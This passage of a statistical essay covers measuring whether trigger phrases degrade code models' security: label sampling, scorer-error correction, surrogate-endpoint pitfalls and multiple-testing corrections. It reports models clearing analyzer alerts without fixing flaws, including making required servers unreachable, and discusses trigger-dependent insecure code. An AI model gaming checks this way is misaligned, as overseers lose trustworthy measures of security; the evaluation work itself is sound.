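The labels should come from the experiment itself and cover the same tasks in both arms. If the model answers each task several times, the evaluator should sample whole tasks and calculate the standard error by task, since the scorer may repeat a mistake on similar programs.

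A computer should choose the tasks at random. If experts pick programs that look suspicious, the average gap between scores and labels in their sample won't match the gap in the full set. The evaluator should shuffle the programs, blind the experts as they would a model judge, and hide the scorer's verdict and the expected result. Arawjo adds that evaluators must use separate data to improve a judge's prompt. Otherwise, they fit the judge to the labeled programs and underestimate its errors on the rest.

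A random sample can use unequal probabilities as long as they are known. Many audits check only flagged programs, but unflagged ones are often more informative when the baseline is poor. In the invented data set without the trigger, a flagged program is almost certainly vulnerable, while it is uncertain whether an unflagged one is. The most efficient split of 150 labels is therefore 75 flagged and 75 unflagged programs, although only 32% of programs are unflagged. With the trigger, it is 89 flagged and 61 unflagged. Using these splits would narrow the interval from ±7.4 points to ±6.9.

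The evaluator then has to weight each group by its share of all programs. Without weights, the estimate of the vulnerable share from the half-and-half sample would be 72% instead of 80%.

Liu, Zou and colleagues tested this kind of sampling on data sets with complete human labels (*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, 2026). They divided items into ten groups by score, labeled the same fraction of each group, and took a weighted average. On human preferences between model answers, sampling without these groups had a 7% to 62% higher mean squared error. After grouping, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. An evaluator who samples this way can therefore often skip the correction formulas.

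Liu and colleagues also tried giving more labels to groups where the scorer seemed uncertain. Across 19 question-answering systems, this changed the error by anything from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scorer was almost certain about its top group, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but human reviewers had rejected 23% of the group's answers. Labeling the same fraction of each group is safer unless a pilot has measured how much the expert verdicts vary within each group.

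Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition and sets an absolute minimum of 15. Thirty is far too few to measure a small effect at a poor baseline. If 85% of programs are insecure at baseline, a sample of 30 would include only four or five secure ones.

### Splitting the budget

With the best *λ*, the variance in each arm simplifies to

Var = *p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *ρ*²)/*m* + *ρ*²/*N*]

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

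*m*/*N* = √[(1 − *ρ*²)/*ρ*² × (cost of a score)/(cost of a label)]

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule. In its example, the judge cost about a sixteenth as much as the stronger model that supplied the reference labels. With 1,000 scores and labels for only 50 of them (5%), about 90% of the variance came from having so few labels. The best share to label was about 17%.

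Human experts cost much more. Suppose that generating and scoring a program costs 5 cents, an expert label costs $20, and *ρ*² is 0.26, as for the small fine-tuned judge at an 85% baseline. The rule then gives a labelling rate of 8.4%. A budget of $6,000 per arm would buy about 3,450 scored programs and 290 labels, which together are as informative as 380 labels without scores. Spending the whole budget on labelled programs would buy only about 300 labels, so the scores are worth having, even though 97% of the money still goes to the experts.

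Using a weak judge may make the estimate less precise than spending the whole budget on labels. If a judge score costs a sixteenth as much as a label and the judge's *ρ*² is 0.03, splitting the budget by the square-root rule gives a variance about 6% higher than labels alone.

Scoring more programs also can't replace a large labeled sample. Detecting a rise from 85% to 90% takes about 680 programs per arm if all are scored without error. With 10,000 scores per arm from the imperfect scorer and a *ρ*² of 0.26, it still takes about 510 expert labels per arm.

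### Working without labels

An evaluator who reads someone else's results may have no labels. The simplest approach is then to assume a limit on the scoring error. If neither arm's rate is wrong by more than 5 points, the difference can be wrong by up to 10. Crayton applied this limit to the reference labels for three comparisons between prompts, and only the largest, at −16.7 points, was certain to keep its direction. CrowdStrike's 8.2-point shift for Tibet would fail this test, because opposite errors of just over 4 points in each arm could erase it, even before allowing for chance.

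Another option is to repeat the Rogan-Gladen correction with a range of plausible error rates. Zhang and colleagues did this for a hypothetical gate that reports defects in 10% of cases. With a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. They had not measured specificity and based the sensitivity on recurring problems instead of individual responses, so they present the result only as a rough indication.

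Probabilistic bias analysis, a method from epidemiology, also takes into account how likely each possible error rate is. The evaluator chooses a distribution for the sensitivity and false-alarm rate in each arm, draws a value from each, uses them to correct the results, and adds random sampling error. Repeating this thousands of times gives an interval that reflects both sampling error and scoring error.

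For the Tibet result, if CrowdStrike's judge made four misses and four false alarms in its 85 checks, its estimated sensitivity is about 89% and its estimated false-alarm rate is about 8%. With these rates in both arms and 250 independent responses per arm, the corrected shift is 10.2 points, with an interval from about +1 to +19. If the error rates vary independently in each arm, with a standard deviation of 5 points for sensitivity and 3 for false alarms, the interval widens to between −3 and +23 by a normal approximation. Those standard deviations are guesses, and a reader who trusts the judge more can use smaller ones. If the same errors affect both arms, the error rates should be correlated between arms, which narrows the interval.

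A tipping-point calculation finds how much the judge's error rates would have to differ with and without the trigger to explain the whole result, so it doesn't require choosing distributions. If Tibet had no effect on the code, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about 9.5 points higher with the trigger, rising from about 8% to 18%. A change in sensitivity alone couldn't produce the shift, because sensitivity is already near 90% and would have to rise by about 60 points. CrowdStrike could therefore test whether judge errors explain the result by having experts review only the flagged programs for false alarms.

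A much smaller increase in the false-alarm rate would make the result statistically insignificant. The interval for the raw 8.2-point shift starts at about 0.8 points, so an increase of one point would bring its lower end to zero.

At an 85% baseline, a modest rise in the scorer's sensitivity could produce the same shift. Reviewing flagged programs would reveal little, so the experts would need to look for missed flaws among the unflagged programs in both arms.

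## Whether fewer or more alerts mean a change in security

Many evaluators lack the expert labels needed to correct a scorer's errors, so they count alerts. Even if an analyzer is fairly good at picking out insecure programs, a trigger could change the number of alerts without changing the number of insecure programs, or the reverse.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades in surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of the outcome that matters because they are cheaper or faster to obtain. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of strokes. Even a surrogate that predicts the outcome well can be a poor guide to how a treatment affects it.

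### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have irregular heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients have almost four times the risk of cardiac death (Fleming and DeMets, 1996, *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*). Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the irregular beats. US regulators approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, although no trial had checked whether they prevented deaths. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

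The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then compared the drugs with placebos. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs clearly worked on the surrogate. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebos (3.5%). Later results also showed a higher risk of death with moricizine.

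A surrogate can also mislead for one treatment and work for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of treatments that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Analyzers may likewise track the effect of a security reminder but miss the effect of a political word.

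### Four causal diagrams

Fleming and DeMets draw four diagrams of how a surrogate can fail. The table applies them to code security, with poor coding habits in place of the disease, an alert as the surrogate, and a successful attack as the outcome.

| Causal diagram | Example in code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor habits lead to alerts and, separately, to exploitable flaws | A model that forgets login checks also leaves debugging statements in its programs, and the analyzer flags only the statements | Deleting the statements removes the alerts and leaves the software open |
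| Poor habits lead to flaws by several routes, and the new prompt affects only the route that passes through alerts | Advice about SQL injection stops that flaw, but the model still forgets login checks | Alerts fall much more than successful attacks |
| The new prompt affects flaws by a route that bypasses alerts | A trigger makes the model hash passwords weakly, and the analyzer has no rule for that | Attacks succeed more often, with no change in alerts |
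| The new prompt affects the outcome by a route unrelated to the usual poor habits | The model rewrites a program to satisfy the analyzer and introduces a new flaw | Alerts fall while the software gets worse |

When a trigger experiment finds no change in alerts, the main worry is a case like the weak-hashing example. In medicine, Fleming and DeMets think side effects like those in the last row are the most important reason surrogates fail. They could only speculate about which diagram applied to each failed surrogate, because nobody fully understood the diseases or the drugs. Evaluators of code are better placed because they can read the programs from both arms and attack them.

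### A paradox in 200 programs

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) describes an extreme failure called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are highly correlated.

In this invented example, a model writes 100 programs as usual and another 100 with guidance on how to avoid alerts.

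| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged programs | 60, of which 36 are exploitable (60%) | 20, of which 16 are exploitable (80%) |
| Unflagged programs | 40, of which 8 are exploitable (20%) | 80, of which 32 are exploitable (40%) |
| All programs | 44 exploitable | 48 exploitable |

In both arms, a flagged program is at least twice as likely to be exploitable as an unflagged one. Guidance cuts the number of flagged programs by two thirds. With guidance, 48 programs are exploitable, compared with the 28 expected if flagged and unflagged programs had stayed as risky as before. The number is higher because guidance removes the alerts from 20 exploitable programs without fixing them and introduces flaws into another four.

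### Prentice's conditions

In 1989, Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates, under which a test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) sets out four conditions for meeting this standard.

- The treatment affects the true outcome.
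- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
- Among patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The last condition, that the surrogate captures the whole effect, is the hardest to meet. It failed in CAST, where the drugs raised the death rate among patients whose irregular beats they could suppress. It also fails in the invented example, where the guidance raises the exploitable share of unflagged programs from 20% to 40%.

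Researchers can't easily confirm this condition, because a small study that finds no significant difference will appear to satisfy it.

Meeting the condition may still not be enough when the surrogate has more than two levels. Artificial data from Buyse and Molenberghs can be recast as severity ratings for code. Suppose that 20% of programs rated low are vulnerable, 50% of those rated medium and 80% of those rated high, both with and without a trigger. Without the trigger, 500 programs divide into 50 low, 300 medium and 150 high. With it, they divide into 150 low, 100 medium and 250 high. The share rated high rises from 30% to 50%, but 280 programs are vulnerable either way. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* argues more generally that meeting the criterion doesn't let researchers infer an effect on the true outcome from an effect on the surrogate.

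For code scorers, the condition is also too strict. In the earlier example, the scorer has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80% in both arms, and the trigger raises the vulnerable share from 80% to 88%. The flagged share rises too, as it should, but the share of unflagged programs that are vulnerable rises from 56% to 70%, so the scorer fails Prentice's condition. The condition suits a surrogate on the causal path to the outcome, whereas an alert is only an imperfect measurement of a flaw already in the program.

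The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. In *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, Buyse (2011) says that Prentice's definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about surrogates in general.

### The proportion explained

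Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin relaxed the strict condition in 1992. They asked how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − *β*ₛ/*β*

Here *β* is the treatment's effect on the true outcome, and *β*ₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. They suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of this proportion was above a value such as 0.5 or 0.75.

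Buyse and Molenberghs object that a study can meet this standard only if the treatment has an overwhelmingly clear effect on the true outcome. Their main example is a trial of interferon for an eye disease, in which the drug was harmful. Within a year, 54% of the 87 treated patients lost at least three lines on an eye chart, compared with 38% of the 103 on placebo. The surrogate was losing two lines within six months. With log odds ratios, the published counts give a proportion explained of about 45%, but the remaining effect is so uncertain that the surrogate might account for all of the harm or none of it. The method is even less useful for a trigger, because evaluators don't yet know whether the trigger affects security at all.

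The proportion explained also gives an absurd result for scorers. With the scorer above, the trigger multiplies the odds that a program is vulnerable by 1.83, both overall and within the flagged and unflagged groups. Adjusting for the alerts leaves this ratio unchanged, so the proportion explained is zero. The same happens for any imperfect scorer with equal error rates in both arms, however accurate it is.

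Buyse and Molenberghs propose two other quantities. The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the outcome agree among individuals in the same arm. In the eye trial, patients who lost two lines by six months had about 18 times the odds of losing three lines within a year. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate, which was about 0.94 in this trial.

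For a scorer with equal errors, the relative effect in percentage points is 1/*J*. An evaluator could estimate this ratio for one trigger and use it to convert a change in alerts into a change in security for another. But this assumes that both triggers have the same ratio, and the cholesterol trials show that such an assumption can fail badly.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Researchers test that assumption by collecting many trials and checking whether those with larger effects on the surrogate also tend to have larger effects on the outcome. They usually summarize this trial-level association with *R*², the share of the variation in outcome effects that a straight line through the surrogate effects accounts for.

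*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* applies the idea to AI products, treating each change to a prompt or model as a trial, a test score as the surrogate, and real users' response as the outcome. The paper proves that Prentice's conditions can hold exactly in every trial even when effects on the surrogate do not predict effects on the outcome at all. Conversely, a scorer with constant error rates fails Prentice's test, but its measured effects are always J times the true ones, so its trial-level *R*² is 1 apart from sampling error.

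Trial-level data also give a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the surrogate that supports a confident prediction about the direction of the outcome. In the paper's main example, a customer-support agent, *R*² is 0.6, and a change must improve the test score by 2.94 points before the risk that it harms users falls to 10%. The threshold rises to 4.84 points if *R*² is 0.3 and falls to 1.85 if it is 0.9. The differences in trigger experiments are only a few points, so they could easily fall below such a threshold.

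The threshold can also be larger than any possible change. The same paper analyzes 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but *R*² was only 0.02. The estimated threshold was 134 points, but the largest possible change was 100, so no difference in ratings would justify choosing a headline without an experiment. This is an unusually hard test, since a clear headline can remove the reason to click.

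Pooling different kinds of trials can make a surrogate appear to predict the outcome well even when it has no predictive value within each kind. The paper constructs two classes of changes, each with an *R*² of zero. One class tends to improve both the score and the outcome, and the other tends to worsen both, so pooling them gives an *R*² of 0.81.

### Code written to satisfy an analyzer

Lunghi and colleagues provide some of the best data for comparing changes in alerts with changes in code security. They tested several ways of using alerts to make a model write safer programs. In two of these, Comment and Steering, Semgrep checks the code after every line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged code and the model continues with the warning in a code comment (Comment) or in the prompt (Steering). They also ran an older method, FDSP, with both Bandit and Semgrep. In FDSP,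 the model repairs finished programs using the analyzer's report.

The table gives the results on RiskyPy, the benchmark whose tasks tend to trigger alerts. Each cell shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks with a working, alert-free program, then, after the slash, in the share with a working program that the model judge rated secure.

| Strategy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
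|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | +24.7 / 0.0 | +28.8 / +0.5 | +12.3 / −6.8 |
| Steering | +21.9 / −2.7 | +25.1 / −4.1 | +47.0 / +11.9 |
| FDSP with Bandit | +27.4 / −4.1 | +27.9 / −4.1 | +43.8 / +13.7 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | +28.8 / −4.1 | +29.7 / −4.6 | +48.4 / +9.1 |

The alert-based measure improved significantly in all 12 comparisons. The security measure improved significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek.

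Low statistical power could explain some of this gap. RiskyPy has only 73 tasks, and the judge agreed with each human expert on only about three quarters of programs, so the judge would probably understate a real gain. But the security measure fell in seven of the 12 comparisons, and the judge's errors would not turn a gain into a loss on average if its error rates were the same before and after the guidance.

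This is largely because the models broke their programs. Some alerts are easy to fix, for example by replacing an XML parser with a safer one that works the same way. Others require redesigning the program, for example to avoid Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. Lunghi and colleagues recorded the result of Steering for each program and each rule that interrupted it. DeepSeek produced a working, secure program in place of an insecure one in 25.0% of these cases and broke a working program in 5.5%. The figures were 1.5% and 21.2% for the smaller Qwen model, and 6.5% and 16.9% for the larger one.

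In another 8.6% to 12.1% of cases, depending on the model, the alert disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure. Some of these programs may have had a flaw unrelated to the alert.

The published rates imply that the secure share of working programs rose in all 12 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-72B and the Bandit version of FDSP, for example, it rose from 42% to 59%, but the share of programs that worked fell from 83% to 52%. If FDSP mostly broke insecure programs, the programs that still worked would look safer even if it fixed nothing. Because of this selection problem, which refusals also cause, the share of all programs that both work and are secure is the better outcome here.

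### When the fix makes the server unreachable

BaxBench, which tests running web applications with exploits, showed a clearer failure. With DeepSeek, Steering cut the share of applications that Semgrep flagged from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that the exploits broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that both worked and resisted the exploits also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

The cause was BaxBench's most common alert, which flags servers that accept connections from any address, a setting the task requires. To clear it, the models typically made the server accept connections only from its own machine. Users, functional tests and exploits could then no longer reach the application. The prompt included an instruction to ignore warnings that conflicted with the task, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases.

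The applications that still worked were no safer than before. By the published rates, about 41% of working applications were exploitable without Steering and 40% with it. An exploit is usually much better evidence than an alert, but exploit results alone would also have been misleading here.

### A trial-level sketch

The 12 RiskyPy comparisons can illustrate a trial-level analysis. Changes in the alert-based measure and changes in the security measure have a correlation of 0.89 (*R*² = 0.79). On the fitted line, security improves only if the alert-free share rises by more than 30 points, because clearing alerts also broke programs. The surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest rise for which a 95% prediction interval excludes a loss of security, is about 44 points. Only two of the 12 comparisons exceed it.

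This correlation mostly reflects a difference between models. It is −0.20 among the eight Qwen comparisons and 0.95 among the four DeepSeek comparisons, but the DeepSeek figure depends entirely on Comment, and the correlation among the other three is negative. Alerts would not have helped an evaluator choose a strategy for either Qwen model, even though the pooled correlation makes them look like an excellent surrogate for security.

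Other features of the data inflate the correlation. Both measures count only working programs, so anything that breaks programs lowers both. The two measures also come from the same programs, and each model's four strategies share one baseline, so a chance error in that baseline shifts all four results together.

### Why triggers may be a milder case

These results may be too pessimistic for trigger experiments. In three of the four strategies, the models were asked to remove alerts while writing or repairing code in response to the analyzer, and in the fourth, Comment, notes in the code served the same purpose. A trigger gives the model no information about alerts, so any change it causes in their number comes from a change in how the model writes code, which is more likely to reflect a real change in security.

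Doctors may have made a similar mistake with CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), a review, argues that they extended the trial's findings from patients with recent heart attacks to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

The study by Lunghi and colleagues includes a small test of this argument. In a strategy called Self-Refine, the model criticizes and revises its own program without an analyzer. With DeepSeek on RiskyPy, this raised the alert-free share by 16.4 points and the secure share by 11.0, or about 0.7 points for each point of alert-free share. For the three analyzer-guided strategies that helped DeepSeek, the secure share rose by only 0.2 to 0.3 points for each point of alert-free share. However, with Qwen2.5-72B, Self-Refine lowered the secure share by 9.1 points and the alert-free share by only 0.5. The drop in the secure share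 was not statistically significant, but it suggests that alerts might miss harm even when a strategy doesn't aim to remove them.

The analyzer used to score a model's code could also have influenced its training. Tessa and colleagues describe HexaCoder, a method that uses CodeQL to create examples of secure code for training models. A model trained this way might learn to avoid CodeQL's alerts without learning to avoid the underlying flaws. If a trigger disrupted that behavior, alerts could rise with no change in security.

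Evaluators can create a similar problem by choosing which results to pursue. If they try a hundred phrases and report the one with the most alerts, they are selecting for an effect on the surrogate, the alert count, much as drug companies might select compounds that suppress irregular heartbeats. That phrase may lead the model to write longer programs or use a library for which the analyzer has more rules.

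### Data that would show whether alerts track security

For a single trigger, the evaluator can use a check from *Causal Judge Evaluation*. The evaluator first uses a labeled sample to learn what level of quality each of a model judge's scores predicts. When the scores come from a new model or prompt, the evaluator labels another small sample and tests whether the predictions are still right on average. In an experiment with five versions of a chat system and GPT-5 as the reference, predictions learned from the original version also held for three others. The check detected that they failed for the fifth, which was deliberately unhelpful.

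A trigger experiment needs this check because predictions learned from the plain prompt understate the trigger's effect. For the scorer with 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity, about 94% of flagged programs and 56% of unflagged programs are vulnerable without the trigger. Applying those rates to the alerts in the trigger arm gives an estimate of 81.7% vulnerable when the true share is 88%. The estimated effect would therefore be less than 2 points, when the true effect is 8 points. Detecting this error with 80% power would take about 180 labeled programs from the trigger arm, even if the rates for the plain prompt were known exactly.

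Showing that alerts are a good surrogate for exploits across triggers in general would require data on both for many triggers. Nobody appears to have published such data. Hirundo has already attacked applications written for several customers, so it could make a start just by running an analyzer on the same code.

A full study might use 30 phrases, including political terms and harmless controls. Suppose the phrases' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points on both measures. With a baseline near 50% and 625 programs per phrase for each measure, the standard error would also be about 2 points. Noise would then account for half of the measured variation in each, and a true *R*² of 0.6 would appear as 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. With 2,500 programs per phrase for each measure, it would appear as 0.38. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* describes how to subtract the known noise and recover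 the true value if errors in the two measures are unrelated. The evaluator should therefore count alerts in one set of programs and run exploits on another. With 2,500 programs per phrase in each set, 30 phrases would require 150,000 programs, about five times as many as CrowdStrike collected per model.

The evaluator should separately analyze prompts with much larger effects, such as security reminders. Pooling them with the other prompts to make the relationship between alerts and security easier to measure could produce a strong correlation even if alerts didn't predict how political words affect security.

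Until such data exist, alerts are best for choosing which trigger phrases to study further. Fleming and DeMets recommend a similar approach in medicine, using surrogates in early screening trials and the true outcome in the trials that decide whether a drug works. An evaluator could count alerts for every phrase and then run exploits on the code for the most suspicious ones. They should also attack the code for a random selection of the phrases that seemed harmless, because otherwise they would miss any trigger that causes only flaws the analyzer can't detect.

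## Testing many triggers without false alarms

When an evaluator screens many phrases, one will score worst even if none has any effect. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions of its system prompt with one plain version. Suppose the model writes vulnerable code 19% of the time with every version, and each rate comes from 250 independent responses. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest of 120 such rates will be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. The worst version should look about 6 points worse than the plain one. In roughly a quarter of such experiments, it would look at least 8.2 points worse, which is the published shift for an industrial control system in Tibet.

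### What 120 comparisons do to a p-value

Taken alone, the difference between 27.2% and 19% has a p-value of about 0.03. But the chance of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, grows with the number of tests. For *m* independent tests at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95^*m*, which is 64% for 20 phrases and 99.8% for 120.

The chance of at least one false positive is lower when tests share data than when they are independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests. For 120 phrases compared with one plain arm of the same size, the chance works out to about 81%.

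The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 120 comparisons, the threshold is 0.0004, and the Tibet result's p-value is about 70 times that. A version with 250 responses would need a vulnerability rate of about 33% to meet this threshold.

The Islamic State result comes much closer. With 250 responses per arm, 42.1% against 22.8% gives a p-value of about 0.000004, which passes easily. If the model refused 61% of the requests, only about 98 answers remain, and the standard error formula used so far gives a p-value of 0.0006, which narrowly fails. A common variant of the test, which pools the two arms to calculate the standard error, gives 0.0003, which narrowly passes. A result this close to the threshold shouldn't be reported as a clear success or failure. Neither calculation accounts for which requests the model refused.

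CrowdStrike also writes that "several modifiers" produced significant deviations from the baseline. With 120 harmless phrases, about six should differ significantly by chance on average, but the number varies widely because every comparison uses the same plain arm. If the plain arm's measured rate happened to be 5 points too low, more than 20 harmless phrases would look significantly worse on average, compared with fewer than one if the rate was exactly right.

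The calculations above don't pair the responses by task. CrowdStrike could do this with its unpublished data, and the Tibet result might become stronger. If task difficulty accounts for half of the variance and the effect is the same on every task, pairing would lower the p-value from 0.03 to 0.002. If task difficulty accounts for more than about 60%, the result would pass even the Bonferroni threshold.

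### One set of p-values, five corrections

Suppose an evaluator compares eight phrases with a shared plain arm and gets the p-values below. I invented them so that every procedure gives a different answer. The other columns show the threshold each p-value must meet.

| Phrase | p-value | Bonferroni | Dunnett | Holm and Hochberg | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
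| B | 0.0070 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.0082 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| D | 0.0105 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| E | 0.0120 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| F | 0.0340 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| G | 0.0470 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0.4000 | 0.0063 | 0.0080 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, seven phrases are significant. **Bonferroni** correction leaves only phrase A significant. It works however the tests are related, and a reader who wants to apply it to a result in someone else's paper needs only that result's p-value and the number of tests.

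**Holm** compares each p-value, starting with the smallest, with 5% divided by the number of phrases not yet tested. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold, here D's, and keeps A, B and C. Holm is valid whenever Bonferroni is and never finds fewer effects, so an auditor who has all the p-values has little reason to use Bonferroni.

**Hochberg** uses the same thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. H, G and F fail. E passes, so every phrase with a smaller p-value passes too, including D, whose p-value is above its own threshold. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US drug regulator's guidance on testing several outcomes, warns that Hochberg can fail to control false alarms when tests are negatively correlated. Phrases that share a plain arm usually have positively correlated results, so Hochberg is a reasonable choice here.

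**Dunnett's test** is for several arms that share one control. It calculates how large the biggest difference is likely to get by chance, allowing for the overlap between comparisons, and keeps A and B. It needs the data, not just the p-values. Arawjo criticizes the habit of using Bonferroni when comparisons share items and are strongly dependent, but for 120 phrases the gain from switching to Dunnett's test is modest. Its threshold would be about 0.0008, so a version would need to look 13 points worse instead of 14.

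**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the phrases an experiment flags. It compares the *i*th smallest of *m* p-values with a threshold of 5% × *i*/*m*, and flags every phrase up to the one with the largest p-value that meets its threshold. Here it flags phrases A to F.

The four other procedures hold the familywise error rate at 5%. Choosing between them and Benjamini-Hochberg depends on how the flagged phrases will be used. Holm or Dunnett is appropriate if each flagged phrase will become a public accusation against a company, because even one false positive would be harmful. Benjamini-Hochberg is more suitable if flagged phrases only go on to a second round of testing, since a few false positives then matter less than missing a real trigger.

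The 5% in Benjamini-Hochberg limits the share of flagged results that are false, averaged over many experiments, including those that flag nothing. It doesn't limit that share in any single experiment, though *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether models' preferences are consistent, explains that if it declares *k* results significant, at most about 5% of *k* should be false. When triggers share a plain arm, false positives come in bunches, so most experiments might have none and an unlucky one might have dozens.

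The correction procedures often agree on real data. When Gupta and colleagues tested Gemini's correctness under 18 personas, eight p-values were below 0.05, but only one persona remained significant after correction, and it was the same one under Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

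The evaluator also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple testing. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias toward users, corrects across the words tested within each comparison but not across its nine subject areas, models and measures. It therefore treats patterns across subjects as only descriptive. An evaluator testing triggers on five models with three scorers faces the same choice, and one who makes it after seeing the results can usually find a grouping that favors the answer they prefer.

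### Enlarging the plain arm

Every comparison uses the plain arm, so extra responses there improve all of them at once. With *n* responses for each of *k* phrases and *n*₀ for the plain prompt, the variance of each difference is proportional to 1/*n* + 1/*n*₀. For a fixed total, it is smallest when

*n*₀ = √*k* × *n*

With 120 phrases, the plain prompt should get about 11 times as many responses as each phrase. CrowdStrike's 30,250 responses per model would then divide into roughly 2,530 for the plain prompt and 231 for each phrase. At a baseline of 19%, the standard error of each difference from the plain prompt would be 2.7 percentage points, down from 3.5 with equal groups. Equal groups would need about 69% more responses to reach the same precision.

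A larger plain arm also makes it much less likely that one unlucky baseline will make dozens of phrases look harmful, because the baseline's standard error would fall from 2.5 points to 0.8. These figures assume independent responses. If the trigger's effect varies a lot between tasks, adding repeats of the same 50 tasks to the plain arm helps less.

### How drug trials avoid most of the cost

A drug could affect survival, pain, hospital visits and many other outcomes, and a trial that corrected for testing all of them would need many more patients. Trials usually avoid this by naming one primary outcome in advance. The FDA notes that a single primary outcome raises no multiplicity problem, so the trial can test it at the full 5% level.

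Other outcomes can then follow in a fixed sequence. Each one gets the full 5%, but testing stops at the first failure, so the order matters. In FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59, so the second doesn't count as significant, even though its p-value of 0.001 would have passed a Bonferroni correction.

Gatekeeping extends this to groups of outcomes. In a serial design, researchers test the second group only if every outcome in the first is significant. In a parallel design, one significant outcome in the first group is enough, but researchers have to use a suitable correction within that group. When a significant result leads to several branches of tests, the FDA advises splitting the 5% between them.

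The guidance is about outcomes, but FDA says the same issues and methods generally apply to other sources of multiplicity, such as testing several doses. For triggers, the primary hypothesis could be that politically sensitive phrases as a group make the code less secure. Six of the eight geopolitical phrases on CrowdStrike's list are sensitive in China: Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong. If the experiment was a 12-by-9 grid, it has 18,000 responses to prompts with these phrases to compare with the 3,000 responses to prompts with no geopolitical phrase.

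This example uses invented results. The baseline is 19%. Each of the two groups of phrases gets a significance level of 2.5%, which the Holm correction divides among the phrases in that group.

| Step | Phrases compared with no phrase | Shift | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All six | +2.5 points | 0.002 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2 | Uyghurs and Falun Gong | +4.5 points | below 0.0001 | 0.025 | Yes |
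| 2 | Four places | +1.5 points | 0.07 | 0.025 | No |
| 3 | Falun Gong | +6.0 points | below 0.0001 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | Uyghurs | +3.0 points | 0.004 | 0.025 | Yes |

The pooled test in step 1 has 80% power to detect an average shift of about 2.2 points. A comparison of one prompt version with the plain one, using 250 responses each and a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests, needs a shift of about 17 points for the same power. Most of the difference comes from using the same data to test for an average shift across versions rather than a shift in one particular version.

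This method can miss a real effect when an earlier test fails. Suppose that "based in Tibet" had raised the rate by 2.9 points, with a p-value of 0.005, while the other three places had each added about 1 point. The evaluator could not claim an effect for Tibet, because the test of the four places as a group would have failed. Testing all six phrases separately with Holm would have found the effect. If only one of the six phrases had an effect, of 6 points, the average effect would be 1 point, and the first test would miss it about three times in four.

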